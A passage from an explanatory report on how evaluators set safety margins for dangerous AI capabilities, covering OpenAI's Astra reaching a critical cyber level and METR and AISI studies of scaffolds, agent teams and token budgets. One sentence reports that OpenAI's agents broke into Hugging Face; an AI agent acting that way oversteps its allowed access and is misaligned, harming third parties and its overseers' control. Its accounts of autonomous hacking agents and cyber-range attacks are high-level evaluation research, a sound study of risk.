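OpenAI applied this rule in August 2026 to Astra, a model still in development. After new tests and expert assessments, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, further evaluations had convinced OpenAI that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding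 each step.

Before this confirmation, OpenAI had already imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company slowed down partly because of the test results and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

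The warning came before release, in time for OpenAI to add protections while it still controlled the model. But Astra was probably already at the danger level by then. OpenAI gained time by acting before it was certain, not by setting the warning level well below the danger level. That approach can work for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would not have helped if enhancements had taken a released model past the danger level.

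### How wide the margin has to be

A developer needs some forecast of G to know that a margin is wide enough. In 2024 Eli and Joel, two researchers contributing to SaferAI's risk assessments, tried to estimate how the gains from enhancements grow over time. They extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues and arrived at very rough rates of improvement, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and direct measurements on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a compute-equivalent gain averaged over ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to those. They described their write-up as preparation for experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork, so it is better evidence of how little anyone knew in 2024 than of any particular growth rate.

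A developer does not need an exact forecast, since any margin safely above G will do. But the less it knows, the wider the margin has to be, and a very wide margin makes the alarm uninformative. For example, AISI's 2026 estimate of about 14 hours on cybersecurity tasks suggests that an alarm at METR's proposed 1-hour limit would go off for every leading model, although the two scales are not the same.

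METR's answer was that a developer should often respond to an alarm by pausing to build better tests before it pays for protections against a danger that may not exist. METR designed its protocol to take under a month and cost less than $2 million, so ten evaluations a year would cost at most $20 million. Protective measures can be much more expensive. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026 added about 20% to the inference compute of the work it covered. Its security changes also delayed research.

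Anthropic has moved in this direction. Under its 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of capability did not justify those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation instead.

An alarm that leads only to more testing is easier to accept, but it also gives the developer a way to avoid stronger measures. METR warned that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wanted, which would defeat the purpose of committing to a threshold in advance. It therefore wanted independent experts to scrutinise new evaluations, and the public to be able to do so where possible.

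### When the weights are public

Testing for misuse depends on how the evaluators compare with the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this comparison no longer holds if scaffolds or training methods improve radically after a developer releases the weights. The evaluators would then have to stand in for the whole machine learning research community, including its future discoveries.

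Before releasing an open model, a developer can at least measure how capable existing methods could make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss. It trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. These versions still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. The experiment directly measured how much further training could improve the model's dangerous skills, and it used more expertise and computing power than most attackers have. But it covered only methods OpenAI knew in 2025, and people can keep improving copies of gpt-oss indefinitely.

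METR, which did much to develop the method of testing with a safety margin, said in January 2025 that testing a model's capabilities before deployment is not enough by itself to manage the risks.

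## How large the gap is today and whether it can be predicted

In METR's 2024 experiment, about a year of work on scaffolds added 8 percentage points to the success rate of a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned. Developers have since trained their models much more directly to work as agents, and users can afford far larger inference budgets. The safety margin needed now depends on how much scaffolds and inference budgets still improve performance, and on whether evaluators can predict those gains.

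### Scaffolds for models already trained as agents

In February 2026 METR tested whether commercial scaffolds outperform the general-purpose ones it uses in its own evaluations. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. With Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. With GPT-5, it compared OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the best-rated one.

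Neither commercial scaffold, Claude Code or Codex, was clearly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR bootstrapped its results, repeatedly drawing random samples from them, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the model's time horizon.

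The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the commercial scaffolds. People mostly use them interactively, while METR's agents work alone, and METR's adaptations of both scaffolds were still rough. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

AISI found a much larger effect on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks. It compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent that outside developers had built. In late 2024 the better scaffolds increased the average success rate by "almost 40%", which could be a relative increase or percentage points. Even a new, stronger model in the minimal scaffold did not match the best agent of the previous generation. By the time AISI published its results in December 2025, the gap was narrowing.

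Both findings can be true. AISI compared the best of many scaffolds with a minimal one, and the gap was widest for models from 2024. METR compared competent scaffolds with one another, using models from the second half of 2025. During training, those models had probably learned much of the planning and error correction that earlier models needed a scaffold for.

AISI suggested other possible reasons for the convergence. Scaffold developers may not have caught up with the newest models, or SWE-bench may be saturated, with scores too high to leave much room for improvement. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation, since the top SWE-bench entries are now too close to rank. But among models submitted with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between the best and worst was 15.6 points, compared with a median of 5.4 points between repeat submissions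 of the same model and scaffold.

A bad match between model and scaffold can still make a test underestimate the model. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code. GPT-5.4 completed 95% of 39 tasks with Codex but only 51% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, which more often abandoned the original code and wrote its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with CORE-Agent, completing 100% of the tasks compared with 92% with Claude Code. An evaluator who had chosen CORE-Agent because it worked well with Opus would have underestimated GPT-5.4 by 44 percentage points.

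It is also unclear whether the effect shrinks as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on general-assistant tasks such as web research. Starace expected the stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. But with runs affected by a software fault excluded, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on the harder tasks, 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds. With those runs counted as failures, its gap was 14 points. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, and Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

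These results favour testing with several good scaffolds, including the developer's own. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. In the study by Nadgir and colleagues, for example, Opus 4.5 scored 82% with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For each task, both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 succeeded with at least one scaffold, so anyone able to pick the right scaffold for each task would have scored 100%.

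### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run several copies of a model as a team. Some comparisons from 2026 show no benefit from this when a single agent gets the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did at least as well as teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same limit on reasoning tokens. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team and a single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of simulated household tasks, even though the team had two to three times the compute.

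Teams did better on long projects that an agent can keep improving. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 5.5, each spent $300 making a piece of software faster. The single agent made it 1.65 times as fast, and the team made it 2.13 times as fast.

The broadest comparison covers 12 tasks, including writing fast code for AI chips, formalising mathematics and exploiting a flaw in a web browser. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters 12 hours per task. They ran 100 copies, either separately or as ten teams of ten whose members shared notes with each other, and kept the best result. The teams of ten beat the separate copies on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were on average 27% higher in relative terms. They also beat a single team of 100 on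 all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

A simple statistical model explains why small teams can win. If one attempt has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, and scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N independent attempts is

μ + σ · a(N),

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. On the browser task, which has a scale of 0 to 16, single agents averaged 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The expected best of 100 is therefore 3.75 + 0.75 × 2.51, or about 5.6. Teams of ten averaged 5.40 with a standard deviation of 0.92, so the expected best of ten teams is 5.40 + 0.92 × 1.54, or about 6.8. That is 21% higher, and the measured advantage was 17%.

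The method needs a reliable way to recognise the best result, which is often available in cybersecurity because an exploit either works or doesn't. Wang and colleagues found that, with a stronger model, teams of agents added little on tasks that were easy for the model but still clearly helped on hard ones. The hard tasks matter most for early warning, so a test that uses only single agents may miss part of the achievable gain.

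### A larger inference budget

Giving an agent more tokens is the easiest enhancement to make. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests of seven models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent. The 59% is almost certainly a relative increase, because a gain of 59 percentage points on the main range would be about 19 of its 32 steps, and the best single run of any model completed only 22.

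AISI also ran shorter cybersecurity tasks in a joint study with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of all AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded these tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether this held in other fields. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five more benchmarks. They used one simple scaffold throughout, which summarised earlier work when the model's input grew too long and let the model submit new answers until it began repeating itself. Each model attempted every task in ten separate runs, and in half of them it learned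 whether its answers were correct. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
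| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, even with a budget more than 600 times larger. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and less where feedback is weak. Safety margins may therefore need to be wider for cyber capabilities than for skills an agent cannot easily test on a computer. But HealthBench is only one benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues warned that a different scaffold or grading method might show larger gains.

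Success rates also depend on how people divide the budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten separate attempts instead of one long one, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and some of the newest models did worse with separate attempts. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget because they made better use of one long run.

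### Whether older models predict the gain

The gain from a larger budget differs between models, so evaluators can't measure it once and add the same amount to every model's safety margin. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results of cyber tests much, because many models soon got stuck. Newer models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A margin based on the models of early 2025 would probably have been too small a year later.

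AISI has estimated how fast this gap is growing. For models released over the past year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Suppose that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget and that growth at the larger one is 60% faster. After six months, the ratio between the two horizons will have grown by a factor of

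2^(0.6 × 6 / 4.7) ≈ 1.7.

For current frontier models, the larger budget lengthens the horizon about sevenfold, from 2 hours to 14. If the trend continued, half a year from now the increase would be about twelvefold, and a developer's margin based on the sevenfold figure would be too small.

Newer models are also more capable without any enhancement. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research.

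AISI obtained its doubling times with a simple scaffold and a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, so they mostly reflect new models, including any further training the developers did before release. They leave out what a user could add with a better scaffold or more tokens. A sevenfold longer horizon from a larger token budget is about 2.8 doublings, which would take new models roughly 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling. AISI also calculates from METR's results that horizons on software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the twofold improvement that METR thought a Codex-trained GPT-5 was unlikely to exceed would equal about four months of new models.

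A new model is tested separately, so the margin for the old model doesn't have to cover the new one's progress. But a single buffer such as Google's has to cover both new models and enhancements. New models extend the horizon by about 30% in three months if it doubles every 8 months, and by about 56% if it doubles every 4.7 months.

The boundary between an old model and a new one is not always clear. In spring 2026 AISI received a later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name as the version it had already tested, and this later version completed a cyber range no model had solved before. Capability can also jump abruptly between models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have given little indication of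 how soon a successor would succeed every time.

### Capability curves and their cost

Evaluators can recover much of the early warning by reporting a curve of scores over a range of token budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. They can get the whole curve from runs at the largest budget by recording how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded in each run, then counting the share of runs that had succeeded by each point. If the curve has flattened, more tokens will probably add little with the same scaffold. If it is still rising, evaluators can lower the score that triggers an alarm to allow for further gains.

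Evaluators can also use a curve of success rate against token budget to estimate the effect of cheaper tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which would be about 5.4 in this example. If the price of tokens fell to a tenth, an attacker could buy ten times as many for the same money, and the success rate would rise by about 18 points. An evaluator could include that increase in the margin before prices fell.

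The measurements are affordable for short tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of the 71 cyber tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues would cost about $3,550 per model. But if every doubling of the token limit adds the same number of points, each doubling costs twice as much as the last for the same gain. AISI also finds that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would take. An hour-long task needs millions of tokens, and a week of work needs billions. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from cheaper runs, but it does not yet know how well this can work.

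Even a complete curve covers only the scaffold and model that produced it. For example, when Wei and colleagues improved their hacking agent for less than $36, rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than repeating the task, so a curve based on repetition alone would have been too low. The gain of more than 40% was relative, so the agent reached a success rate of at least 81%, though on a test set of only 36 tasks. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase both the number of attempts and the steps per attempt until scores stop rising, and that evaluators show they have done so.

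Curves also require tasks that the best models cannot yet do. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's suite of short cyber tests every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.
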